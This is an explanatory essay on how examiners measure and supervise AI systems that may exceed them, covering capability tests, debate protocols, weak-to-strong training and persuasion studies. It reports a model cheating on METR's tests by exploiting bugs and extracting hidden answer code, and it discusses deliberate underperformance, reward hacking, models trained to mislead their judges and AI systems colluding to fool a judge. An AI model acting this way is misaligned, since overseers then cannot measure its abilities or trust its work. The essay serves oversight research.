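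Results on real work vary much more between kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's own AI agents, working alone, succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. An examiner who tested only the monitoring tasks would show that the agents are at least that good at monitoring, but could badly overestimate them as researchers.

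### When a failure counts

Failing a test is evidence of an upper limit on ability only if the examinee tried and could use her best methods. Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that OpenAI had designed to help it manage the puzzles, but 62.7 percent with the standard software that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, uses for every model. An examiner who knew only the lower score might have concluded that more than a third of the test was beyond the model.

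Critics object that rival developers can't use OpenAI's software. This is a good objection to ranking Astra by the higher score, since a ranking should compare examinees under the same conditions. But it is irrelevant to measuring the best an examinee can do, because that requires the examiner to provide whatever helps that examinee most.

Safety filters can also make a model look less able than it is. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested AI agents on long tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law, and the best model scored 12 percent. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5, which came first, and Astra, which came third. Without the three fields in which the filters intervened, Astra comes first. A blocked answer in biology doesn't show that the model is ignorant of biology. Every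 model scored zero in law, so that part of the test couldn't rank them.

Repeating a test doesn't remove a flaw that affects every attempt. Suppose an examiner thinks it equally likely that an examinee can or can't do a task. If the examinee can do it, she succeeds on half of her attempts when the test is fair, but there is a 20 percent chance that a flaw, such as a missing tool, makes success impossible every time. If the test were certainly fair, five failures would reduce the chance that she is able to do the task to about 3 percent. Because the test may be flawed, they reduce it only to about 18 percent, and even a thousand failures leave it at about 17 percent. To reduce it further, the examiner has to change the conditions and see whether the examinee still fails.

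An able examinee may also underperform on purpose.

*On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) argues that tests of unfamiliar agents tend to underestimate them, as people have long underestimated animals and members of other cultures. An examiner could present a task and reward the agent in infinitely many ways, so there may always be an untried combination that would lead the agent to do better. Animal researchers face this problem when they can't tell whether an ape didn't understand a puzzle or just didn't want the reward.

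Some limits on performance can be proved mathematically, without a test. Nobody can force a win at noughts and crosses against correct play, however intelligent they are. Turing's proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will halt also applies to every future AI that runs on a computer. But such proofs exist for very few useful tasks.

### Three measurements of one model

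A test can measure an agent's ability only if the agent passes some tasks and fails others. METR usually measures an AI model by its 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR had too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail.

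Cheating made the uncertainty much worse in the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported in June that Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Sol exploited bugs in the test or used strategies that the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

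To see why the figures can differ so much, suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves two honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on five.

- If cheating counts as failure, the model scores 20 percent, which is its honest success rate only if it would have failed all five tasks without cheating.
- If cheating counts as success, it scores 70 percent, which assumes that it would have solved all five.
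- If the examiner leaves out the five attempts, it scores 40 percent, which assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others.

The examiner can be sure only that the model solved two of the tasks honestly. The third assumption is especially doubtful if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

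The choice of how to count cheating also affects rankings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's usual count, and less impressive than Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, Sol's estimate would be far above both. METR turned to other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on figures from the company that made the model.

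Even an accurate time horizon measures success only on tasks like those in the test. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's figures, and forecasts derived from them, greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a time horizon of only a few hours on real work, although METR had given the older Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours. The two figures don't contradict each other, because real tasks often have unclear goals and depend on other people's work.

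METR has since added more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The staff's judgment is harder to check than a program's output because there was no answer key, but a test without such tasks would leave out much of what researchers do.

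### A formula for universal intelligence

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that covers every task a computer could simulate. They treat a task as an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards and responds to its actions. An agent *π* has this level of intelligence:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over all computable environments *μ* whose total reward stays between 0 and 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent therefore gets a high score by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones.

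No examiner, however able, can calculate this score. There are infinitely many environments, and no general method can find *K*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. Suppose a program could calculate *K* for any text. A second program could then use it to go through all texts in order and print the first one with a *K* above a billion bits. If the second program, including the first, were a million bits long, it would be a million-bit description of a text whose shortest description is over a billion bits. That is impossible, so no program can calculate *K* for every text.

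An examiner can still test a finite sample of environments. Levin's *Kt*, which Hernández-Orallo used to measure difficulty, also avoids the problem with *K* because it counts running time, so the search for the best program can stop. But *On the universal definition of intelligence* objects that if the examiner can't test every environment, the ones he tests will always be somewhat biased relative to the ones the agent will face.

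The bias was severe in an early attempt to build such a test. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* describes a trial with people and a simple AI algorithm. The results couldn't establish which was more intelligent, although the researchers assumed that people were. The method for generating environments favours simple ones so strongly that it would practically never produce one that required advanced thinking. Such a test would be even less useful for distinguishing between two agents both far above human level.

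The weights also depend on the programming language. If an environment's shortest program is 20 bits longer in one language than in another, its weight is about a million times smaller in the first language. Two examiners who use different languages could therefore rank the same two agents in opposite orders, even if both could do the calculation.

### Intelligence relative to an evaluator

*Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) makes the examiner part of the definition of intelligence. The idea comes from pseudorandomness, in which a sequence counts as random to an observer who can't distinguish it from a truly random one. A coin toss is random enough for someone watching with the naked eye, but not for someone with sensors and a computer fast enough to predict the result.

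In their framework, a capability is a source of acceptable answers. An evaluator puts a series of questions either to the model or to this source, without seeing which, and then accepts or rejects what it has been questioning. The evaluator can distinguish the model from the real capability if the two chances of acceptance differ by more than a chosen tolerance *ε*:

|P(evaluator accepts the model) − P(evaluator accepts the real capability)| > *ε*

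For example, suppose a model gets 90 percent of multiplication questions right, and the evaluator accepts only if every answer is right. A system with the real capability always passes. The model passes 81 percent of the time with two questions, a difference of 0.19, and about 73 percent of the time with three, a difference of 0.27. If the tolerance is 0.2, the model counts as indistinguishable from the real capability when the evaluator asks two questions, but not when the evaluator asks three.

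Murty and colleagues therefore hold that a claim of intelligence means little unless it specifies the evaluator, and that developers who put more resources into a model should also put more into evaluating it. They also rule out an evaluator taken directly from the model under test. A model that checks its yes-or-no answers by answering again would mark its consistent mistakes as correct.

A test result depends on who evaluates it, which matters more to a weak evaluator when the model passes than when it fails. If a weak evaluator can distinguish the model from the real capability, any stronger evaluator who can ask the same questions can too, but a model that passes the weak evaluator's test might still fail the stronger one's. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) makes a related proposal that an intelligent agent, given examples of a concept, can produce new ones that no judge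 from a chosen class can tell from the originals, within a set tolerance.

Murty and his colleagues' framework doesn't explain how an evaluator could judge a capability it lacks. Their evaluators learn from samples of acceptable answers, so they have, in effect, part of an answer key. If no human can do the task, those samples have to come from another source, such as planted answers. The framework also defines success as being indistinguishable from the real capability, so it can show that a model matches a standard but not how far the model could exceed that standard.

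### Knowing that another machine is truthful

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander proves a theorem that seems to support the old claim. If a truthful machine X knows the code of a truthful machine Y, and knows that Y is truthful, then X is more intelligent than Y by his measure. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) applies this theorem to a machine that creates another without help, and so presumably knows the other's code.

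Alexander's measure uses ordinals, which extend the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and many more. He uses certain computer programs as names for ordinals. A program that prints nothing is a name for 0. Any other program that prints only names is itself a name for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals whose names it prints. For example, a program that prints a name for 0 and stops is a name for 1, and one that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever is a name for ω.

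A machine's intelligence is the smallest ordinal above all those for which it knows a name. The proof then goes as follows:

1. X knows Y's code, so it can write a program *P* that prints every program that Y knows to be a name.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that *P* prints only names. That makes *P* a name too, and X knows it.
3. *P* names the smallest ordinal above all those for which Y knows a name, which is exactly Y's level of intelligence.
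4. Since X knows a name for that ordinal, X's own level must be higher.

X can do this without running Y. Alexander accepts that Y might be faster than X and better at solving practical problems, so his measure covers only one kind of mathematical knowledge. It also assumes that machines have unlimited time and know every logical consequence of what they know. The measure assigns no level to an agent that won't list what it knows.

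The theorem implies that a less intelligent machine can't know both a more intelligent machine's code and that the machine is truthful. Knowing that a machine is truthful, in Alexander's sense, means being certain that it will never assert a falsehood on any question his language can express. An examiner who checks 200 answers learns only whether those 200 are right. Lean's kernel can likewise check a proof from a vastly more intelligent author without any guarantee about the author's next proof.

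The obstacle also applies to minds that aren't superior. Alexander cites an earlier result showing that no machine of this kind can know both its own code and its own truthfulness. An examiner who demanded proof of both before trusting anyone would have to reject his equals and himself.

Alexander uses the theorem to question whether machines could go on creating ever more intelligent machines forever. If each machine knew the code and truthfulness of the next, an endless chain would require an endless series of decreasing ordinals, which cannot exist. He points out that two machines could avoid this limit by each writing part of a third and keeping their parts secret from each other, so that neither knew the third machine's full code. A single creator could also give up certainty about its successor's truthfulness and rely on tests.

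### Whether an examiner needs a similar mind

Two preprints argue that examiners can evaluate only minds close to their own, at least efficiently. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is even success over a wide and complex range of situations.
2. To judge it, an examiner must either test that whole range independently or infer the rest from a part.
3. The inference is reliable only if the examiner senses and interprets situations much as the examinee does.
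4. Therefore an examiner with a very different mind can't judge the examinee's intelligence both accurately and efficiently.

*Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025) draws a conclusion only about tests that are both accurate and efficient, so it doesn't rule out a slow, thorough test. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that as two minds diverge, the examiner eventually can't reliably reconstruct the other's intelligence from the interactions available to him. Neither preprint has been peer reviewed.

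Inferring an agent's overall success rate from a sample can be easier than Premise 2 suggests. An examiner who can pick 1,000 situations at random and recognise success in each can estimate the rate to within about 3 percentage points, however large the whole range of situations is. He might still miss a small group of situations in which the agent always fails, so he can't be sure that it does equally well throughout the range. But random sampling requires access to the whole range, and an examiner might not know that some situations exist.

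Premise 3 is too strong, because an examiner can often recognise a result without sharing the examinee's senses. Bats interpret echoes far better than people do, but a researcher can stretch thin wires across a dark room and count how often a bat touches one, without knowing what echolocation is like. If the bat repeatedly avoids the wires, it can clearly detect them. But a researcher who didn't know that bats use echoes might leave a noisy machine running, see the bat hit the wires and conclude that it was clumsy. Unfamiliarity with the examinee is therefore a bigger problem when estimating its maximum ability than its minimum.

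However, a judge with a mind similar to the examinee's may make the same mistakes and so approve them, as the student did when he marked a paper with the same errors as his own.

The argument is strongest for a measurement of general intelligence. Suppose an examiner can observe success in only 10 percent of the situations an agent deals with, and the agent succeeds in 90 percent of those. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 9 to 99 percent, so the examiner can establish only a very low minimum.

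That minimum could fall over time. *Beyond the Imitation Game* argues that AI minds may diverge from ours faster and faster once AI systems explore the world independently and revise how they think, which it says current models cannot yet do. If the examiner could observe only 1 percent of situations instead of 10 percent, and the agent still succeeded in 90 percent of those, the minimum he could establish would fall from 9 percent to 0.9 percent, even if the agent had become more able.

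## Supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors

An examiner can learn a good deal about an AI system's ability from a sample of its work, but a supervisor has to decide what to do with each piece of work. For example, a company may know that its AI system writes correct programs 95 percent of the time and still have to decide whether to install a particular program, which could be one of the incorrect 5 percent.

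### What a supervisor has to judge

Mistakes that hardly affect an exam score can be disastrous for a supervisor. Catching 95 percent of errors would be excellent when marking exams, but if a reviewer catches 95 percent of the security holes in a bank's software, a thief could still break in through any one of the rest.

A supervisor also has to judge what the system is trying to do, and good intentions are much easier to fake than ability. A system can't factor a huge number just by pretending it can. But a cashier who never steals while the manager is watching may be honest or may be waiting for the manager to leave, and the manager can't find out which by watching for longer.

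The supervisor's verdicts can also change the system. Developers commonly train AI models on people's ratings, which makes the models give more of the kinds of answers people approve. If a supervisor approves 10 percent of wrong answers, a system that tries 22 different wrong answers has about a 90 percent chance of getting at least one approved. Training on that approval will make the system give more answers like that one. The supervisor will then approve a larger share of the system's wrong answers, even though he is no worse at judging than before.

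### Can people check a plan they could not have made?

Yudkowsky thinks that checking will fail exactly where it matters most. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, he argued in 2022 that no AI output powerful enough to save the world is one that people can safely check. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) He has in mind a "pivotal act", a step big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that kills everybody. The argument runs roughly as follows:

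1. An AI's plan for such an act must rest on something about the world that people don't know, because otherwise they could carry out the act already.
2. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out all the results of the plan.
3. It isn't safe to approve a plan without working out all its results.
4. Therefore people can't make such a plan safe by checking it.

This is close to the answer-key argument, with "could have foreseen" in place of "could have answered". The third step, which Yudkowsky leaves unstated, is the easiest to doubt. No health minister can work out all the effects of a new vaccine, but ministers are usually right to approve vaccines after trials.

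Yudkowsky says that people in the thirteenth century could have studied the correct design of an air conditioner and still not understood why cold air comes out. That is true, but they could have tested one by switching it on and feeling the cold air. That test wouldn't have shown whether it did any harm elsewhere. Engineers filled refrigerators and air conditioners with chemicals called CFCs, which cooled well and didn't poison anyone. It took more than forty years for chemists to realise, in 1974, that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

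Christiano answered Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called the claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because verifying work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. When a reader asked for examples, he named several, including computer chips, physical theories and computer science papers. He also rejected the idea that safety depends on a single pivotal act, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better methods of alignment research or convincing demonstrations of the risk.

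Both men can be right about the same piece of work, because some claims about it can be easier to check than others. Suppose an AI designs a computer chip. Engineers who can't follow the design can still run programs on the chip and measure its speed, just as one test can confirm a factor of a large number. It is much harder to show that no secret signal will make the chip reveal a password, because the engineers have to rule out every possible signal. If the signal could be any string of 128 bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and testing a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

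A plan to save the world would combine the kinds of claim that are hardest to judge, including a forecast that nobody can check until the results arrive and a promise that nothing else will go badly wrong. A small trial may also be impossible. Most of Christiano's examples allow trials, and most don't come from an author who wants to harm the reader. He concedes that somebody could design a chip to look useful without being useful, but thinks people would find it easier to recognise a good argument against the chip than to design the chip.

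A supervisor with good reason to trust an AI system's aims needs to check much less. Yudkowsky says that nobody could give a full guarantee even about someone equally intelligent who was trying to fool them. Christiano doesn't assume that AI systems will be trustworthy either. He agrees that there is probably no fixed measure of an AI's behaviour that people would be happy for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to maximise. He hopes that judges can become more capable along with the system they judge, with help from other AI systems.

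### Letting two systems argue

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had already proposed one such aid in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, each trying only to win, and a person decides which one has said the most that is true and useful. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which its inventors say has to be tested for each kind of question.

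"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a traveller who asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to compare every destination, because if there were a better one than Bali, Alice could have won by naming it at the start. He only has to judge the last point in dispute, which is how long a passport takes.

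An arithmetic example shows how far debate can narrow a dispute. There are 25 prime numbers up to 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26, and the judge has no time to count.

1. Alice has to say how many there are in each half of the range. She says 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half.
2. She splits that half into 6 primes from 51 to 75, which is right, and 5 from 76 to 100, where there are really 4. Bob picks the range from 76 to 100.
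3. After a few more splits, she is left claiming that a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13 and rules against her.

The judge has done some addition and one division. A dispute about the first million numbers would take about 20 splits, and one about the first 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would take 100.

Irving and colleagues describe the general case with a formula, in which *q* is the question and *H* is a check the judge can do quickly. ∃*x* means "there is an *x* such that", and ∀*y* means "for every *y*".

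- *H*(*q*): the judge answers alone.
- ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*): one system gives an answer *x*, and the judge checks it. This covers the problems in NP.
- ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*): one system gives an answer that passes the check whatever objection *y* another system raises.

Each further round adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the same large class of problems whose answers a single examinee can prove to a weak examiner.

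The second system is necessary because people's judgements aren't formulas. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem about a single examinee fails if the calculation includes questions that only a person can answer. The examiner caught the lie about a sum by putting *x* = 5 into an expression meant only for 0 and 1. He can't do the same with a lawyer's opinion, because a clause in a contract is either fair or unfair, and a fairness of 5 has no meaning. With two competing systems, the judge doesn't need to make this kind of substitution.

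Brown-Cohen and colleagues also address a weakness in the original proposal, which allowed both debaters unlimited computing power. In their version, an honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computing power, even against an opponent with no limit. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the work is, so a lawyer could settle a dispute about a thousand-page contract by reading a few sentences of it. But the AI must be able to write out its reasoning in steps that people could check given enough time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that for any problem debate can decide, the number of points a judge must look at grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds only a fixed number of points.

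### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob could always tell which half of Alice's count was wrong. In Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, people debated physics questions, and a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, even though neither could find the mistake.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a certain 2,048-bit number is prime, and Bob has a proof that it isn't, though nobody knows its factors. Alice picks a number *X* and says that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't always tell which. If he could, he could find a factor by trying different values of *X*, and nobody knows how to find one. So he can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and Alice can say the same about his proof.

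Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. A dishonest debater built one by repeatedly choosing a claim that sounded reasonable, had about an even chance of being true, and would help her case if it were. After enough of these claims, she had either reached a true answer by luck or collected enough false claims to support a wrong one.

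The judge can't safely reject every long argument, because honest ones can be just as long. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false. If he checks 20 steps at random, he has a 98 percent chance of missing the false one, and then he can't tell the argument from a sound one. Barnes and Christiano had no solution and concluded that debate might work only for arguments short enough to search or whose conclusions would hold despite a few mistakes.

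A later set of rules, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues' *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), puts the burden on the debater who makes the argument. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If she can't find an estimate that is clearly wrong, Bob wins.

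Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, and Bob suspects a mistake but doesn't know where. He gives each step a 99 percent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the judge shouldn't accept the conclusion. Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either, so she can't gain on average by attacking any one estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can produce such estimates without much more computing power than Alice.

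This also leads to more false rejections, because a sound argument can fail if its conclusion depends on tiny differences in how likely each step is. An honest Alice therefore needs a "stable" argument, one that small changes in Bob's estimates don't overturn. A programmer who supports her code with many overlapping tests has a stable argument, because the code is still probably right if one of the tests turns out to be worthless. For some true claims, the system may be able to find only unstable arguments, and the judge will then reject those claims.

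The theorem originally had a hidden flaw in one definition. The way it defined stability made the main result wrong, and three of the six authors found and corrected the mistake. Specialists could recognise the flaw once somebody had pointed it out, which is the situation debate tries to create.

### Judges with and without debate

In the first experiments, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a simple image-recognition program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Its accuracy was 88.9 percent when two agents argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, and 59.4 percent without a debate.

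An unreliable AI assistant can also help people when no opponent argues against it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who could chat with a fallible AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues published the best-known result in favour of debate. Judges answered questions about long stories that they hadn't read but the debaters could quote. AI judges were right 76 percent of the time after a debate and 48 percent without one. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without one. But the judges may have gained mainly because the debaters showed them passages from the story. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues let judges see everything the debaters saw, and debate then had no consistent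 advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

More recent experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and may have been told to defend the wrong one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Those who read a debate became more accurate, while those who talked to one adviser became slightly less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the judges were members of the public or weaker AI models.

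| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | 84.9% → 90.4% | not tested |

Carro and colleagues see their result for people as support for debate, and the rise of 16 points is statistically significant. But it is weak evidence that a supervisor could rely on debate. Of the 92 people, 38 chose the right answer at first and 53 did afterwards. Each chose between two answers, and 92 people tossing coins would get 53 or more right about 9 percent of the time. The group also happened to start well below 50 percent, so they would have seemed to improve even if they had guessed afterwards.

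The more confident judges were right more often. Among people who had read a debate, 61 percent chose the right answer, compared with 74 percent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A supervisor could therefore act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to somebody else. When several people's answers were combined by a vote that gave confident voters more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting a group discuss the debate before answering did not improve accuracy.

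The AI judges had less room to improve, since most already gave the right answer about 85 percent of the time or more. Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to start from a false belief about the subject. Under this instruction, debate made Claude Sonnet 4 even less accurate but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. It isn't clear what we can learn about persuasion from these figures, because a model that keeps its false belief may just be following its instructions.

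### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions that make debate work. A strong model tried to solve programming problems or visual puzzles, another copy of it said whether the solution was right and why, and a weaker model gave the verdict. The researchers could check every verdict against automatic tests or a known answer.

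The critic helped with three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, the judge's false acceptance rate was 7.3 to 10 percentage points lower than when the solver defended its own answer without a critic, and its false rejection rate hardly changed. One of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5 percent of the puzzles itself, while the solver, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5 percent. This is further evidence against premise 2 of the answer-key argument, because a judge that could rarely solve the puzzles still got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

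In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. The judges also did less checking of their own after receiving criticism, which they summarised as opinion instead of testing. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it evaluates solutions better than the judge does and the judge checks its criticism. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but anyone considering a critic can test both conditions beforehand on problems with known answers.

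One good criticism gave the judge almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The simplest useful arrangement is therefore an answer, a criticism and a verdict. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking works in nearly the same way. Even a weak model could settle disputes there once a critic had named the error.

Debate may not suit the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers settle their differences step by step instead of trying to beat each other. The weakest judge did 6.3 percent better with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did slightly worse. A weak judge may find it easier to follow two advisers towards an agreement than to choose between two clever arguments. But if both advisers believe the same falsehood, the judge will hear no objection to it.

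### What happens as the gap grows

Most of these experiments test only one gap in ability, but supervisors need to know how the results change as AI systems improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats supervision as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to defeat it. The paper gives AI models Elo ratings in each role and compares these ratings with the models' general ability.

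They expect three stages in any such game. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play at all. Above that level, its skill in the game rises with its general ability. Once it plays perfectly, further gains in ability make no difference. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however much more intelligent one of them is. A supervisor would therefore like to turn his task into a game he can learn to play perfectly, because then no increase in the AI's ability would help it beat him.

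In the debates, the judge acted as the guard. More capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates, probably because each debater faced an equally capable opponent. In Mafia, five players try to work out through discussion which other player is secretly killing them off. More capable models played both roles better, and skill rose faster with capability for the players looking for the killer.

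If the gap is too wide for direct supervision, people could supervise a slightly stronger AI, which would supervise a stronger one, and so on. Smaller gaps make each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is only 59 percent. Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the best number of steps, supervision across a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate and 13.5 percent in Mafia. The rates are lower when the final system is more capable.

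These results come from simple games between models that are now old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about real supervision. But for comparison, Engels and colleagues mention that US rules require aircraft to have less than one fatality per 100,000 hours. A method that fails about half the time would fall far short of such a standard.

The debate figure also assumes that the debaters compete. Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. Yudkowsky expects that they would, because an AI checking another AI's design could approve a dangerous design in return for a share of what the other AI gains. If they did, adding more debaters or critics wouldn't help.

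### Learning from a weaker teacher

In another approach, researchers accept that the supervisor will make mistakes and hope that the AI won't copy them. In weak-to-strong generalization, they train a strong model on answers from a weaker one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as finding out whether the strong model can exceed its weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2023 that it can. With some changes to the training method, GPT-4 reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks after learning from a model about as able as the much weaker GPT-2.

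A pupil can outdo a teacher whose mistakes are random. Suppose a teacher marks one sentence in five wrongly, at random, and the pupil sees 11 sentences that all illustrate the same rule of grammar. If the pupil follows the majority of the marks, the pupil will get the rule wrong only about 1 percent of the time. But if the teacher always gets this rule wrong, the pupil will learn the mistake, and more examples will make the pupil more certain of it. Irving and colleagues likewise say that training on a person's answers can improve on them only by removing errors that aren't systematic.

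Yudkowsky thinks errors in people's ratings are a fatal problem for training powerful systems on them, because the errors are regular and predictable. A powerful system that learnt to predict the ratings perfectly would also learn where people give high marks to bad work. A strong model's existing knowledge may partly counteract this. If it has already learnt grammar, a weaker teacher's marks may only need to show it which task to do, and it may then apply those rules instead of copying the teacher's errors.

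Researchers measure success by the share of the gap in performance that the training closes:

(score after learning from the weak teacher − teacher's score) / (score after learning from correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, and the strong model scores 75 percent after learning from the teacher and 90 percent after learning from correct answers, then learning from the teacher closed half of the gap between 60 and 90 percent. Calculating this share requires an answer key, so a supervisor whose AI works on questions that no one can mark would have to assume that the method works as well there as it did on questions with known answers.

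### Winning the judge over

A model that learns from people's approval can gain more of it by doing better work or by making bad work look better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on approval and asked people with limited time to judge the models' answers. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and by 18 points on programming problems.

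During training, the model had learned to give wrong answers that the judges would pass, though the judges themselves had not got worse. This can happen without any intention to deceive, just as a shop that copies its best-selling labels may end up with misleading ones. Training also makes earlier estimates of a judge's errors out of date, so an examiner who uses them to correct scores afterwards will rate the model too highly.

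Later work suggests that a critic can reduce the problem but not remove it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Carro and colleagues had one model give a solution, another criticise it and the first reply, before an AI judge decided. They call the result the first evidence that models trained through debate are less likely to earn approval without doing the task properly than models trained in the ordinary way on an AI judge's marks. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge made debaters more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

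In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A persuasive system is useful to a supervisor when it is right. But supervisors can't treat being convinced as evidence that the system is right, because a persuasive enough system could convince them of either answer.

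An argument is safer to rely on if the supervisor can test part of it. If a critic says that a program fails when a customer's name contains an apostrophe, the supervisor can type in "O'Brien" and see, however well or badly the critic writes. If the critic says that the program is badly designed, the supervisor has little to go on except how convincing the critic sounds.

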